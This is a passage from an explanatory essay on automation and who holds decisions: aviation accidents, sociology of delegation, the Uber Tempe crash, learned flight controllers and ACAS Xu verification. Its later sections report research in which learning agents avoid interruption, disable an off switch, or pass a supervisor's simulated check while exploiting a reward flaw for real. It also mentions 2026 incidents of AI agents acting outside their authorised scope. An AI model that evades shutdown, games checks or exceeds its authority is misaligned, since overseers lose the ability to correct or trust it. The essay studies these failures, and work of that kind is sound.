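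A fourteenth flight came closer to disaster. In 2003, on an A330 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots pulled the nose up after the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. This resembled the first mistake made over the Atlantic six years later, but the TAM pilots believed the stall warning. It sounded several times, and each time they pushed the nose down, sometimes violently. Their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

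The estimated risk of a crash depends on how many similar events are counted. Counting the one crash with the 13 analysed cases gives a rate of one in 14. The BEA also compared crew statements from 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13, so at least 28 events ended safely. Including them all lowers the rate to one in 29, and it could be lower still because crews may not have reported every event.

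The missing reports also did practical harm. The BEA listed as one factor behind the crash that no one involved had noticed that crews were repeatedly not applying the procedure. Because those flights had ended safely, the industry kept assuming that the procedure was an effective safeguard. The unreported cutout on the Lion Air aircraft did similar harm within a day.

### How far the cases reach on cause

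Accidents of this kind have many causes, in the ordinary sense that the crash would not have happened without them. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, which in AP's summary included faults in design, training and maintenance. MCAS would not have activated without the false sensor reading, and the crew's first correction would have held if MCAS had not repeated its command. Either change alone might have prevented the crash entirely, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of it each factor caused.

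The purpose of an investigation also affects which factors investigators list. The BEA and BFU both state that they investigate to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame, so they naturally emphasise things that somebody can change, such as a warning, a rule or a training course. If they list a factor, that is good evidence that it mattered, but not that it mattered more than the others.

Single cases are most useful for refuting general claims. If a safety case assumes that any trained crew will recognise a failure at once, one competent crew that does not is enough to refute it. Lion Air 610 refuted this assumption for MCAS, and Air France 447 refuted it for the loss of airspeed readings. Both accidents also show that a person can be formally in command, with responsive controls, and still be unable to use them effectively.

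These reports are much worse at showing a trend because, like the simulator study of Boeing 747 pilots, they have no earlier measure of the crew's skill. Even the two Lion Air flights, which shared an aircraft and a fault, differed in their crews, the timing of events and the demands of air traffic control. The first flight shows that recovery was possible, but we can't tell from the two flights which of those differences decided the outcome.

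A better test would include every flight on which an autopilot disconnected unexpectedly, not just the ones that crashed, and measure how long the crew took to respond and how far the aircraft strayed. Many airlines already record the necessary data on routine flights but seldom publish it.

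## Who holds the decision once it has been delegated?

Since the rule change that followed the Überlingen collision, pilots no longer have to choose between obeying TCAS and obeying a controller. That choice now seems to belong to people rather than to the electronics, because engineers wrote the logic that determines which aircraft climbs, and regulators required pilots to comply. Sociologists of technology have studied such handovers since the 1980s, mostly in devices much simpler than aircraft.

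### Door-closers and seat belts

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1992) explains what it means to delegate a task to a device, using the example of a door at a research centre in Paris. The door's automatic closer was out of order on a freezing February day, and somebody put up a notice asking people to keep the door shut.

A centre that wants its door kept shut can train every visitor to close it, but some will always forget. It can hire a porter, so that only one person has to be reliable, but porters cost money and may fall asleep because the job is dull. It can also fit a spring that closes the door. Latour suggests measuring what the device does by imagining the work people would have to do without it.

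The device also imposes conduct on its users, which Latour calls *prescription*. A door with a strong spring slams, so people have to go through quickly and not too close together. Regular visitors learn to do this, but strangers get bloody noses. A hydraulic closer shuts the door gently, but it stores energy from the person opening the door, and Latour's grandmother and small nephews could not push hard enough to get in unaided.

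Latour's other example is his car. One morning he tried to drive without a seat belt, but the alarm was so unpleasant that he gave in after twenty seconds. He then imagines a contest with the engineers. They wire the belt to the ignition, and he has a mechanic disconnect it. They respond with a belt that straps him in whenever he closes the door, so he can't break the law even if he wants to. Latour credits his good behaviour to the whole arrangement of driver, car, engineers and police.

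People have more control over the door than over the last seat belt, because anyone can hold a door open with a foot, while the driver has no safe way around the belt. But the driver had accepted the rule about seat belts when he got his licence, whereas nobody had asked the strangers with bloody noses about the spring.

Latour's test works well on an autopilot. Without one, a pilot would have to correct the aircraft's height continuously for hours. The autopilot removes that work but adds tasks that hand-flying never required, such as checking which mode is active and keeping pressure off the controls. Latour remarks that a crude door-closer requires a skilled user. Similarly, an autopilot that cannot measure terrain requires a pilot who watches for ridges.

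Latour deliberately writes about devices as if they were characters, and he thinks that where we draw the line between people and things is itself a choice. This helps him notice work that other sociologists had ignored, but it is less helpful for finding out who made a decision. Although the spring shapes how people walk through the door, someone hurt by the door would do better to complain to whoever chose the spring.

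The person who holds a delegated decision may be hard to identify. *Artifacts that organize* (Ribes, Jackson and colleagues, 2013) develops another of Latour's examples, the speed bump that replaces a police officer. Unlike an officer, who can wave an ambulance through, the bump slows every vehicle. The work of slowing traffic has passed from the police to engineers, traffic planners and road crews, whom drivers rarely see. Ribes and colleagues conclude that delegation redistributes responsibility and authority, and makes some of the people involved less visible.

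### The user that designers expect

Madeleine Akrich explains in a chapter of *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, edited by Bijker and Law (1992), that designers have to imagine who will use a device, and that they build their assumptions about users' skills, motives and tastes into it. She calls the result a *script* because it sets out roles for people to play, though users may play them differently or not at all.

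Akrich's best example is a solar lighting kit that a French government agency had developed for poorer countries. It had a panel, a battery and a lamp, and looked very simple until she saw people in Africa trying to use it. The wires had a fixed length and non-standard plugs, so the kit did not fit rooms of different sizes. Shops outside the capital did not sell the right tubes or batteries. The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach. The contractor who installed the kits forbade users to call a local electrician and promised to come by twice a year instead.

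The designers wanted the kit to work under all circumstances, so they tried to prevent tampering. They left out a separate switch because somebody might have used it to get into the circuit. They were also trying to satisfy the agency that paid for the kit and the governments that received it, rather than the people who would use the lamp. As a result, Akrich writes, the kit would tolerate "only a docile user".

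An autopilot comes with an assumed role for the pilot. Under the FAA's advice to either leave the autopilot alone or disconnect it, the pilot is a supervisor who never helps it fly. Boeing assumed that a 737 MAX pilot would respond immediately. Pilots did not define either role, though airlines and test pilots have some say in such decisions.

Akrich's second point, that people often use the script to interpret what happens, bears on blame. In Abidjan, the electricity company compared the energy it billed with the energy it supplied, and in one suburb the ratio fell from 0.93 to 0.87 within a year. The company's newspaper announced a "strikeforce". Akrich notes that such a fall can be read as a sign of illegal connections, corrupt employees or trafficking in meters. Each of these readings blames people who had departed from their roles rather than the network. Flight recorders may encourage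 a similar habit, because they store every movement of the pilot's controls but not the meeting at which engineers settled on a threshold.

Accidents can also reveal the earlier decisions. Bijker and Law open their book with an elevated highway in Oakland, California, that collapsed in the earthquake of October 1989. Engineers had known and worried that its concrete pillars lacked spiral reinforcement. The authorities had put off strengthening the highway for lack of money, a shortage that stemmed from political decisions about taxes. Before the collapse, most drivers had no reason to think about any of this.

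### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife?

In *Technik und Handeln*, the German sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer ask who flies a planeload of tourists to Tenerife. The pilot is one correct answer, and they think the airline or the tour operator is just as correct. One could also name the aircraft, the engines or, during the landing, the autopilot or the radio beam it follows. These last answers make no sense if they mean that the device acts alone. But each device contributes something that an observer can check, for example by finding out how far the pilot can still interrupt an automatic sequence and how far the software can correct the pilot.

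To compare these contributions, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer distinguish three levels of agency. At the lowest level, something affects the course of events; at the middle level, it could also have behaved differently; and at the highest, it can explain its conduct when asked. They adapted the levels from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who had meant them as aspects of a single idea of action. A bank clerk and a cash machine are equals at the lowest level, since both count out the money, but they differ in how they can respond when a customer changes her mind and wants small notes.

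An autopilot holding altitude is on the lowest level. TCAS arguably reaches the middle one, because it can call for a climb or a descent depending on what the other aircraft is doing. No current cockpit device reaches the highest level. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, however, say that we can describe some advanced programs *as if* they had intentions, and they wonder whether interpreting other people is always very different. Even if they are right, holding someone to account depends on the highest level. Engineers can find out from its data why TCAS called for a climb, but the people who wrote the rule it followed have to answer for whether it was a good one to build in.

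*Where the action is* (Rammert, 2008) offers a finer scale for devices alone. It runs from passive tools such as a hammer, through semi-active machines and reactive systems with feedback, to proactive systems that start by themselves and co-operative systems that coordinate with each other. Rammert admits that on the first two or three levels the word "agency" adds nothing to an ordinary mechanical description. The table places three familiar loops on this scale and adds who chose the goal, the limits and the exceptions, which the scale leaves out.

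| Loop | Level | Goal | Limits | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude hold | Reactive | The pilot selects it, usually on instructions from air traffic control | Engineers restrict how sharply it can manoeuvre | The pilot can disconnect it; it has no exception for terrain |
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance | Proactive | The air force and engineers set the clearance | Engineers fix how late and how hard it pulls up | The pilot can override it |
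| TCAS | Co-operative | Engineers and standards bodies define a dangerous approach | It advises and the crew normally flies | Regulators let pilots disregard it only if obeying would endanger the aircraft |

The device with the highest level of agency leaves the pilot with the least choice of goal, but committees of people chose that goal long before the flight. A device's level of agency is therefore a poor guide to who holds the decision. The pilot holds most of it with altitude hold, a simple device whose goal is a number on a dial. Even then, nobody in the cockpit decided that the autopilot would make no exception for terrain.

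### From the workshop to the office

Who makes a decision can change because a technology requires it or because somebody wants it to. The historian David Noble, in *Forces of Production* (1984), argued for the second explanation in the case of numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, originally on punched tape, instead of being guided by a skilled machinist. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the method around 1950 with money from the US Air Force.

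In record-playback, a rival to numerical control, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. The machinist still planned the cut, whereas under numerical control programmers in an office planned it from drawings. Noble argued that managers and the air force preferred numerical control partly because they expected it to give them command over the pace and method of work. It did so only in part. Tapes contained mistakes, tools wore down and castings varied, so factories still needed machinists who could tell when to step in.

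Critics have argued that Noble attributes too much of the outcome to managers' wish for power. The air force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curved surfaces, and a recording is no use if nobody can cut the first part accurately by hand. This was a good technical reason for numerical control, whether or not managers cared about discipline. Later research also found that the effects on workers varied. Arndt Sorge and colleagues compared British and West German factories in the early 1980s, by which time the machines had their own computers, and found that German firms more often left programming to people on the shop floor.

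This second criticism is compatible with much of Noble's case. If the decision can be made in an office in one country and in a workshop in another, with similar machines in both, then the technology did not determine who decides, and managers had a choice. The criticism does count against any claim that automatic control always takes decisions away from skilled workers.

Airlines have something like Noble's programming office. An airliner's flight management system can choose the most economical speed, but somebody has to say what time is worth compared with fuel. The airline does this with a number called the cost index, which is the cost of a minute divided by the price of a kilogram of fuel. Suppose, with invented figures, that flying faster saves 10 minutes and burns 600 kilograms more. Flying faster is cheaper if

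10 × (cost per minute) > 600 × (price per kilogram)

or, in other words, if the cost index is above 60. With fuel at $0.80 a kilogram, an airline that values a minute at $40 has an index of 50, and its aircraft fly slowly. At $60 a minute the index is 75, and they speed up. The pilots enter the number and can select another speed if they see a reason to. But an accountant who changes the index has changed how the whole fleet flies, without going near a cockpit.

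The German sociologist Johannes Weyer surveyed pilots about their work with highly automated aircraft and, in *Confidence in hybrid collaboration* (2016), reported broad confidence in the partnership between crew and automation. Pilots are well placed to judge whether the partnership works in routine flight. Their answers are a less reliable guide to whether they could take over when something goes wrong, since pilots can misjudge their own skills, as Gillen found. A survey of confidence also can't show who chose the limits, because pilots may be content with limits that somebody else set.

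### The nearest human takes the blame

When a delegated task goes wrong, the person closest to it is the easiest to identify. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame for something he or she barely controlled, which protects the technological system and its makers. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

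The best-known case on the road happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as safety driver, paid by Uber to watch the road and take over if necessary. She had repeatedly looked down at a phone and did not look up in time.

The NTSB's investigation found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. They had also made it wait one second before responding to an emergency, to avoid sudden braking at false alarms. They had set the car manufacturer's automatic braking to switch off whenever their system was driving.

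The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers too little and doing too little about complacency, and it faulted Arizona's oversight of testing. Some months before the crash, Uber had gone from two employees in each test car to one. Bainbridge's earlier work on automation gave the company reason to expect that somebody alone at night with almost nothing to do would struggle to stay attentive.

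Only one of these parties faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

This fits Elish's pattern imperfectly. Vasquez had a working brake and a clear duty, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to brake, so she was not blameless in the way a pilot might be if the controls had stopped responding. The concentration of blame on her does fit the pattern. Her lapse was the kind a designer should expect, and the people who removed the second employee and switched off the manufacturer's automatic braking had far longer to think about their choices than she did.

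Uber also settled with members of Herzberg's family, and the governor of Arizona suspended the company's tests in the state. Prosecutors charged Boeing itself after the 737 MAX crashes, so the nearest human is not always the only one charged. Elish's idea is a useful warning about a strong temptation to blame the nearest human, but a few well-known cases can't show how often people give in to it.

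### Three readings of delegation

There are three common ways to describe what has happened to control in cases like these.

| Reading | What happens to the decision | What it explains well | What gives it trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control is lost | The person on the spot can no longer make it | A machinist who receives a finished tape | Devices that carry out a rule their users want |
| Control moves | Designers, firms and regulators make it earlier and elsewhere | The cost index; the rule on TCAS | Outcomes that nobody chose |
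| Control is produced jointly | It emerges from people and devices together | Systems in which people and devices keep adapting to each other | Saying who has to answer for it |

The first and oldest reading is that delegation takes control away from people. Pencolé (2021), a philosopher, begins with it in *Automation*, observing that the factory system stripped workers of most of their control over the pace, form and purpose of their labour. Pencolé thinks that handing moral decisions to a machine would dispossess people further only under certain conditions. People often fail to live by rules they sincerely accept because they don't know how the rule applies, lack the will to follow it, or can't tell where their duty ends. Laws and courts relieve them of some of this burden, and a device can do the same.

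His example is BitTorrent, a system for sharing files between users' computers. Its rules favour people who upload as well as download, so users can share fairly without making hundreds of calculations every few minutes. Pencolé tests for dispossession by asking whether the community can still recognise itself in the rules. Automatic ground-collision avoidance passes this test fairly easily, since no pilot wants to hit the ground, but the lighting kit fails it.

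David Mindell, a historian and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defends the second reading in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). He argues that no machine is fully autonomous, because its makers' plans and assumptions shape everything it does. He asks which people are involved, where they are, and what they do and when, rather than whether a machine has replaced them. In one of his examples, an airline can have the autopilot land in fog, or it can have the pilot land by hand with a head-up display, which projects guidance onto the pilot's view ahead. Both methods rely on a lot of computing, so the airline and the regulator decide how much of the landing to leave to the pilot. Schrape (2025) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action* that technology alone does not drive the spread of AI.

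Mindell's questions are the most useful of the three approaches for an investigator because they can be answered. But delegating a decision can make it worse. The engineer who sets a limit has more time to decide than the pilot, but can't see the weather. It's also possible that nobody makes the decision. Before the Überlingen collision, no one had clearly settled which instruction a crew should follow. Regulators hadn't exercised control over that situation, so it would be misleading to say that control had moved to them.

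The third reading starts from these gaps. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) discuss Noah, a boy who is a composite case from child psychiatry. Noah washes his hands compulsively, and in a study he is offered a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance and gives a gentle impulse when he becomes stressed. His therapists don't fully understand how the device processes its data, and its engineers don't treat patients. Noah and his family learn from its signals which situations are hard for him, and the band may adjust its own thresholds as he wears it.

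Kropp and Renner, a sociologist and a psychiatrist, call this *co-agency*. What Noah does next depends on him, the wristband and the therapists, and even the goals of the treatment partly emerge during it. They also point out that a compulsion is itself rather automatic, so the human is not always the one acting deliberately. They conclude that responsibility can't be attributed to separate actors, human or digital, and must be understood as arising within the network.

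The same is partly true of a cockpit. When a pilot and an autopilot trim against each other, they produce a flight path that neither would have produced alone. On an ordinary flight, however, their roles are easier to tell apart than those in Noah's therapy. The pilot selects 5,000 feet, the autopilot holds it, and the flight recorder shows which of them did what.

### Can anyone still be held to account?

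Co-agency could give everybody an excuse. If responsibility belongs to the network, Uber could say that the network killed Elaine Herzberg. Kropp and Renner warn that therapists, technicians and families may each assume that somebody else will take responsibility, and they call assigning responsibility a "productive fiction" that society can't do without.

Calling individual responsibility a fiction concedes too much, because people who jointly cause an accident can each still answer for their own part. Suppose that an accident happens only because an engineer set a threshold badly, a manager cut the training that would have made up for it, and a regulator approved both without looking closely. There is no single culprit, but the engineer can still explain what she knew about the threshold, the manager why he cut the training, and the regulator what he read before he signed.

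Courts and investigators already work this way. After air accidents, according to Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, they go beyond separating human from technical failure and distinguish software from engines and ground maintenance from air traffic control. The NTSB's findings on the Uber crash similarly separated the driver's lapse from the company's decisions and the state's oversight. All of these contributed to the crash, and the NTSB could still criticize particular parties.

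Kropp and Renner distinguish accountability, which means answering for what has happened, from responsibility, which means being expected to act well in future. They also observe that particular people or organisations, never the system itself, authorise the use of an AI system. An authorisation has a date and usually a signature. Someone at Uber approved having one driver in each car, and that person could be asked about the decision whether or not agency on the road in Tempe was distributed.

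So the third reading is compatible with holding people to account, but it doesn't identify who is accountable. Kropp and Renner offer seven guidelines, including keeping a system open to revision, continuously validating its calibration and preserving people's ability to decide without it, as pilots do when they practise landing without the autopilot in a simulator. The guidelines describe how a hospital or an airline should behave, but not whom a victim's family should contact, and Kropp and Renner acknowledge that they don't settle how to organise responsibility.

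Aviation fills part of this gap by naming people in advance. The captain has final authority over the flight, and European rules also require each airline to appoint an "accountable manager". But a captain who has the title without the means to intervene is close to becoming a moral crumple zone. A fairer approach would apply the four means to everyone who contributed, at the time each could have acted. Vasquez had authority over the brakes and about five seconds to act. The managers who set her working conditions had the power to change them and months to do so, though they may have known less about the software than its engineers did.

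This approach works least well when knowledge is scattered. A company may divide its work so finely that each engineer understands one component and nobody understands how the components interact, and then the tracing condition fails. Prosecutors have similar trouble with such companies because they often have to show what a particular person knew. But the people who divided the work and approved the product for use can at least explain why they went ahead with a system that none of them understood as a whole.

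## What changes when the controller is learned instead of programmed?

Nobody writes the rule that a learned controller uses to turn measurements into commands. Engineers choose a goal, a training method and a range of practice situations, and a computer searches for a rule that does well in those situations. With a programmed controller, somebody wrote each part and can explain it, even if the company divided the work so finely that nobody understands the whole product.

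### A formula and a policy

The altitude controller described earlier used the formula θ = k₁e − k₂v. In level flight, the command is the gain k₁ times the error. Anyone who knows the two constants can calculate the command by hand for any situation, including ones nobody has tested.

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward instead of a formula. The reward is a score for each moment of flight, and training changes the controller until it collects as much reward as possible. The rule that maps each situation to a command is the controller's policy. It is usually a neural network, which passes the measurements through layers of simple calculations containing thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training looks for the weights that maximise the expected total

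J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

If the controller loses one point per second for every 100 feet of altitude error and 0.1 points for every degree by which it changes the pitch, then a pitch change of up to 5 degrees is worthwhile if it removes 50 feet of error one second sooner. If the engineer forgets the pitch penalty, the controller may hold altitude very well but change pitch so sharply that it throws passengers around the cabin.

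People still supply the purpose, as Samuel insisted, because they wrote the reward. But the controller's commands come from a long search that nobody can retrace by hand, and engineers may find out which behavior their reward favors only when they watch the trained controller act.

Some controllers learn by copying examples instead of by trial and error. The best-studied case in aviation, a set of neural networks for avoiding collisions, learned to reproduce a table of advice that other software had calculated.

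### From the simulator to the aircraft

Learning by trial and error involves many failures, so engineers usually train flight policies in a simulator, where crashes do no damage and a computer can run many flights at once. The policy's first commands are close to random. After each batch of flights, the training program adjusts the policy's weights to make the commands that led to high reward more likely.

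The real aircraft will differ from the simulated one: it may be heavier, or its elevator may respond a few hundredths of a second later. A policy that came to depend on an instant response could, much like Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator, cause oscillations. Engineers vary the simulated weight, delays and winds at random during training so the policy can't depend on one exact value. This helps only with the differences they thought to vary, so they need test flights to look for the rest.

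Engineers also have to decide whether learning stops before the controller goes into use. If they freeze the weights, the same measurements will produce the same command on the thousandth flight as on the first. Their tests stay valid, and pilots can get to know how the controller flies. But a frozen policy repeats any mistake on every aircraft in the fleet until engineers replace it.

An adaptive controller keeps changing its weights in use. This may help it cope with a worn engine or a damaged wing, but by the time a pilot takes over from it, it is no longer the controller that engineers tested. Conventional controllers can also adjust their own gains in flight. An engineer can set a safe range for each of two gains, but can infer very little about how the aircraft will behave from a limit on one weight among thousands.

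Regulators are still deciding what to require of learned controllers. The European aviation regulator, EASA (2026), has proposed extending its technical guidance on AI to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human user is remote or absent.

### The four means of intervention

A pilot who sees "altitude hold" on a display knows the controller's goal and roughly what it will do next. A learned policy may have no named modes, only a stream of elevator commands. Inspecting the policy itself doesn't help much. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write in *Reluplex*, a paper on verifying neural networks, that large networks are impossible to reason about by hand because their structure makes them incomprehensible to people.

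How much information the pilot loses depends on which loops the policy replaces. If it replaces only the innermost loop, the pilot still selects an altitude of 5,000 feet and can see whether the aircraft is holding it. If one policy does everything from choosing the route to moving the elevator, the pilot has no intermediate goals to check. Designers can keep some of those goals visible by training separate policies for separate loops, though this may reduce performance.

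The pilot may also have less time to respond. A policy is trained in a limited range of conditions. Outside that range it still produces a command, because the network can calculate an output from any numbers, and the command may look just as definite as a good one. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected because engineers had written a check for airspeeds that disagreed. Engineers can add checks to a learned controller too, but they have to know what to check for. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that software monitoring a system in operation often has no known right answer to compare the system's output with. The pilot's first warning may then be the aircraft's movement, after some of the time to respond has already passed.

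Pilots may lack the skill to take over from a learned policy if it flies in ways that they never do. A policy could hold an aircraft close to a stall with dozens of small corrections a second because this earned slightly more reward. A pilot who took over there would face a situation that no pilot would have entered and no training course covers. Programmed controllers can cause the same difficulty, since some fighter aircraft are unstable by design and no pilot could fly them without a computer. But the designers of those aircraft knew that and planned for it, whereas a learned policy's behaviour may be unexpected. Engineers can reduce the danger by penalising unfamiliar manoeuvres when they train the policy, or by letting pilots practise takeovers from the states it tends to reach.

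Authority changes least, because a disconnect switch cuts the link between the controller and the control surfaces whether the commands come from a formula or a neural network. Like the cutout switches on the 737 MAX, however, it stops further commands without undoing earlier ones.

### Can training teach a controller to avoid interruption?

An off switch could become less useful if the controller keeps learning while in use. Training reinforces behaviour that earns more reward, so if interruptions reduce reward, training could gradually steer the controller away from the places where people interrupt it, even if the controller has no desire to stay switched on.

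*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. Trips outside therefore earn only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still want the outside boxes more.

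Orseau and Armstrong's first step is to have the interruption override the robot's action, so that it doesn't look like part of the task. Whether this is enough depends on how the robot learns. They compare two standard methods, both of which keep an estimate of how much reward each action in each situation will eventually bring. After every step, the methods move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the *best* next action

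Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action *actually taken*

An example adapted from one of their proofs shows the difference. A survey drone at a junction can take a short cut through a valley or go the long way round. Entering the valley earns 1 point, and carrying on earns another and returns the drone to the junction. The long way earns 0.9 and returns it there in one step. Each reward counts half as much as the one before it (γ = 0.5), so always taking the valley is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always going the long way is worth 1.8.

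Now suppose that the operator overrides the drone half the times it is in the valley and turns it back to the junction, for 0 points. If V is the value of always choosing the valley,

V = 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5V)

which gives V = 1.67. This is less than 1.8, so Sarsa, which counts the overrides, learns to go the long way. The operator now has nothing to interrupt, because the drone no longer flies where the operator was watching it.

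Q-learning also learns that turning back earns little. But it bases the value of entering the valley on the best action available there, which is still to carry on. That value stays at 2, so the drone keeps taking the short cut and keeps getting interrupted. A simple change gives Sarsa the same property. After an override, its update uses the action the policy would have chosen instead of the one the operator imposed.

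The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The number of situations must be finite, and the learner must be able to get from any situation to any other. It must try every action in every situation infinitely often, while its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Interruptions may become almost certain over time, but they can't be certain from the start, or the learner would never find out what happens when it isn't interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is correct. Even under these assumptions, the bias disappears only in the long run, so the proofs don't guarantee anything about the first thousand flights.

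A real aircraft breaks one of these conditions, since it can't reach any other state after a crash. A simulator that resets after each crash comes closer to meeting it. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a table with an entry for every situation and action, whereas a flight policy is usually a network that handles continuous measurements. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy, without such a table, could easily be made safely interruptible. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike and colleagues class both Sarsa and policy gradient, a common method of this kind, as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this.

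Safe interruption is harder when several controllers learn at once. El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues (2017) showed in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the conditions that ensure safe interruptibility when learners take account of each other's actions are not enough when each learns independently. If the learners can detect interruptions, discarding some of their observations solves the problem.

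*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that a method's response to overrides depends on the quantity it optimises, and in particular on whether that quantity takes the overrides into account. This corrects the earlier suggestion by Leike and colleagues that Sarsa responds to interruptions because it learns about the policy it is following, while Q-learning can learn about a different one. A version of Sarsa called virtual Sarsa also learns about its own policy, yet it ignores overrides just as Q-learning does.

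Researchers tested four methods on two small grid games. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent disables an off switch. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random.

| Learning method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
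| Evolution strategy, which searches for the highest total reward | Yes | No |

No training method produced an agent that did well at both accepting an operator's overrides and avoiding damage to itself. Training that ignores overrides also ignores other reasons why a command might not be carried out, including damage the agent does to itself. Engineers would want an adaptive flight controller to accept the pilot's overrides and still avoid manoeuvres that wreck the aircraft's elevator. Langlois and Everitt say that a designer can sometimes get both by deciding which changes to the agent's commands to treat as overrides and which as part of the task.

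In another test, the agent could do its task in a simulation or for real, and it could exploit a flaw in either version for extra reward. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first checked its policy in the simulation and forced it to abort if the policy exploited the flaw there. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa produced policies that exploited the flaw in both versions and kept getting caught. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced a policy that completed the simulated task properly but exploited the flaw in the real one. Langlois and Everitt prefer the policies that got caught because they make the mistake in the reward obvious.

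That result should worry anyone who plans to approve a controller by watching it in a simulator, but it arose under special conditions. The policy could distinguish the simulation from the real task, and training had rewarded it for passing the check. Training an ordinary flight policy without such a check would create no comparable pressure to behave differently under test.

Freezing the policy removes most of the difficulty, because a frozen policy can't learn from a pilot's use of the switch. Orseau and Armstrong say that interrupting a policy that has finished learning is the easy case. The policy can still be biased by its training, for instance if an instructor or an automatic safety system often overrode it in the simulator. General-purpose AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, so findings about narrow flight policies are not enough to draw conclusions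 about them.

### What verification can prove about ACAS Xu

Formal verification is meant to prove a statement about every possible input in a given range, whereas tests only sample a controller's behaviour. The standard example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It does a similar job to TCAS but advises turns instead of climbs or descents. Its inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, both speeds and a few other measurements. Its output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

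The designers calculated the best answer for a huge grid of situations and stored the results in a table. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes the table, which takes up over 2 gigabytes, as too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Each has 300 nodes and about 13,000 weights, and together they need less than 3 megabytes.

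Each node adds up its inputs and outputs the sum or zero, whichever is larger. If you knew which nodes were outputting zero, the network would reduce to ordinary linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 nodes with two states each allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids trying them all. It searches for an input that would violate the chosen property, temporarily allowing node values that break the sum-or-zero rule and correcting them as it goes. It splits the problem into a node's two cases only when the corrections to that node don't hold. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the nodes was enough.

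If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the range. Katz and colleagues proved that in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead, none of the 42 networks they tested would output "clear of conflict". They proved another property, about distant, slower aircraft, for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. They also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. The proofs have a small gap because Katz and colleagues could not fully rule out an error from the program's rounding.

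None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Advice that is sensible at each moment can still add up to a bad flight path, so a proof of safety has to include how the aircraft moves and how the advice changes from second to second. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) gave such a proof for two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu.

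Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then tried to check all 45 networks. They rounded the networks' input measurements to a grid to leave a finite number of cases, and worked backwards from every possible collision to see whether the aircraft could have reached it from a safe distance. They made the problem as easy as possible by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that turns immediately, and an intruder that flies straight.

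Bak and Tran usually found a failure in less than a minute. When they replayed these cases on the original networks, without the rounding, the aircraft again came within 500 feet of each other. In one case, a faster aircraft was coming up from behind and would have missed, but the networks turned the slower one back into its path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. The direction to the intruder had just passed the point where the angle jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but far apart as numbers. Bak and Tran strongly suspect that this jump caused the failure. A pilot supervising that aircraft would have had a few seconds to notice that the advice had become wrong.

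Ordinary testing would probably have missed some of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used to evaluate the original networks. When the two aircraft were at the same height, each batch contained about 17 failures. When they started at different heights and converged, the average was 0.07 failures per batch, so most batches contained none.

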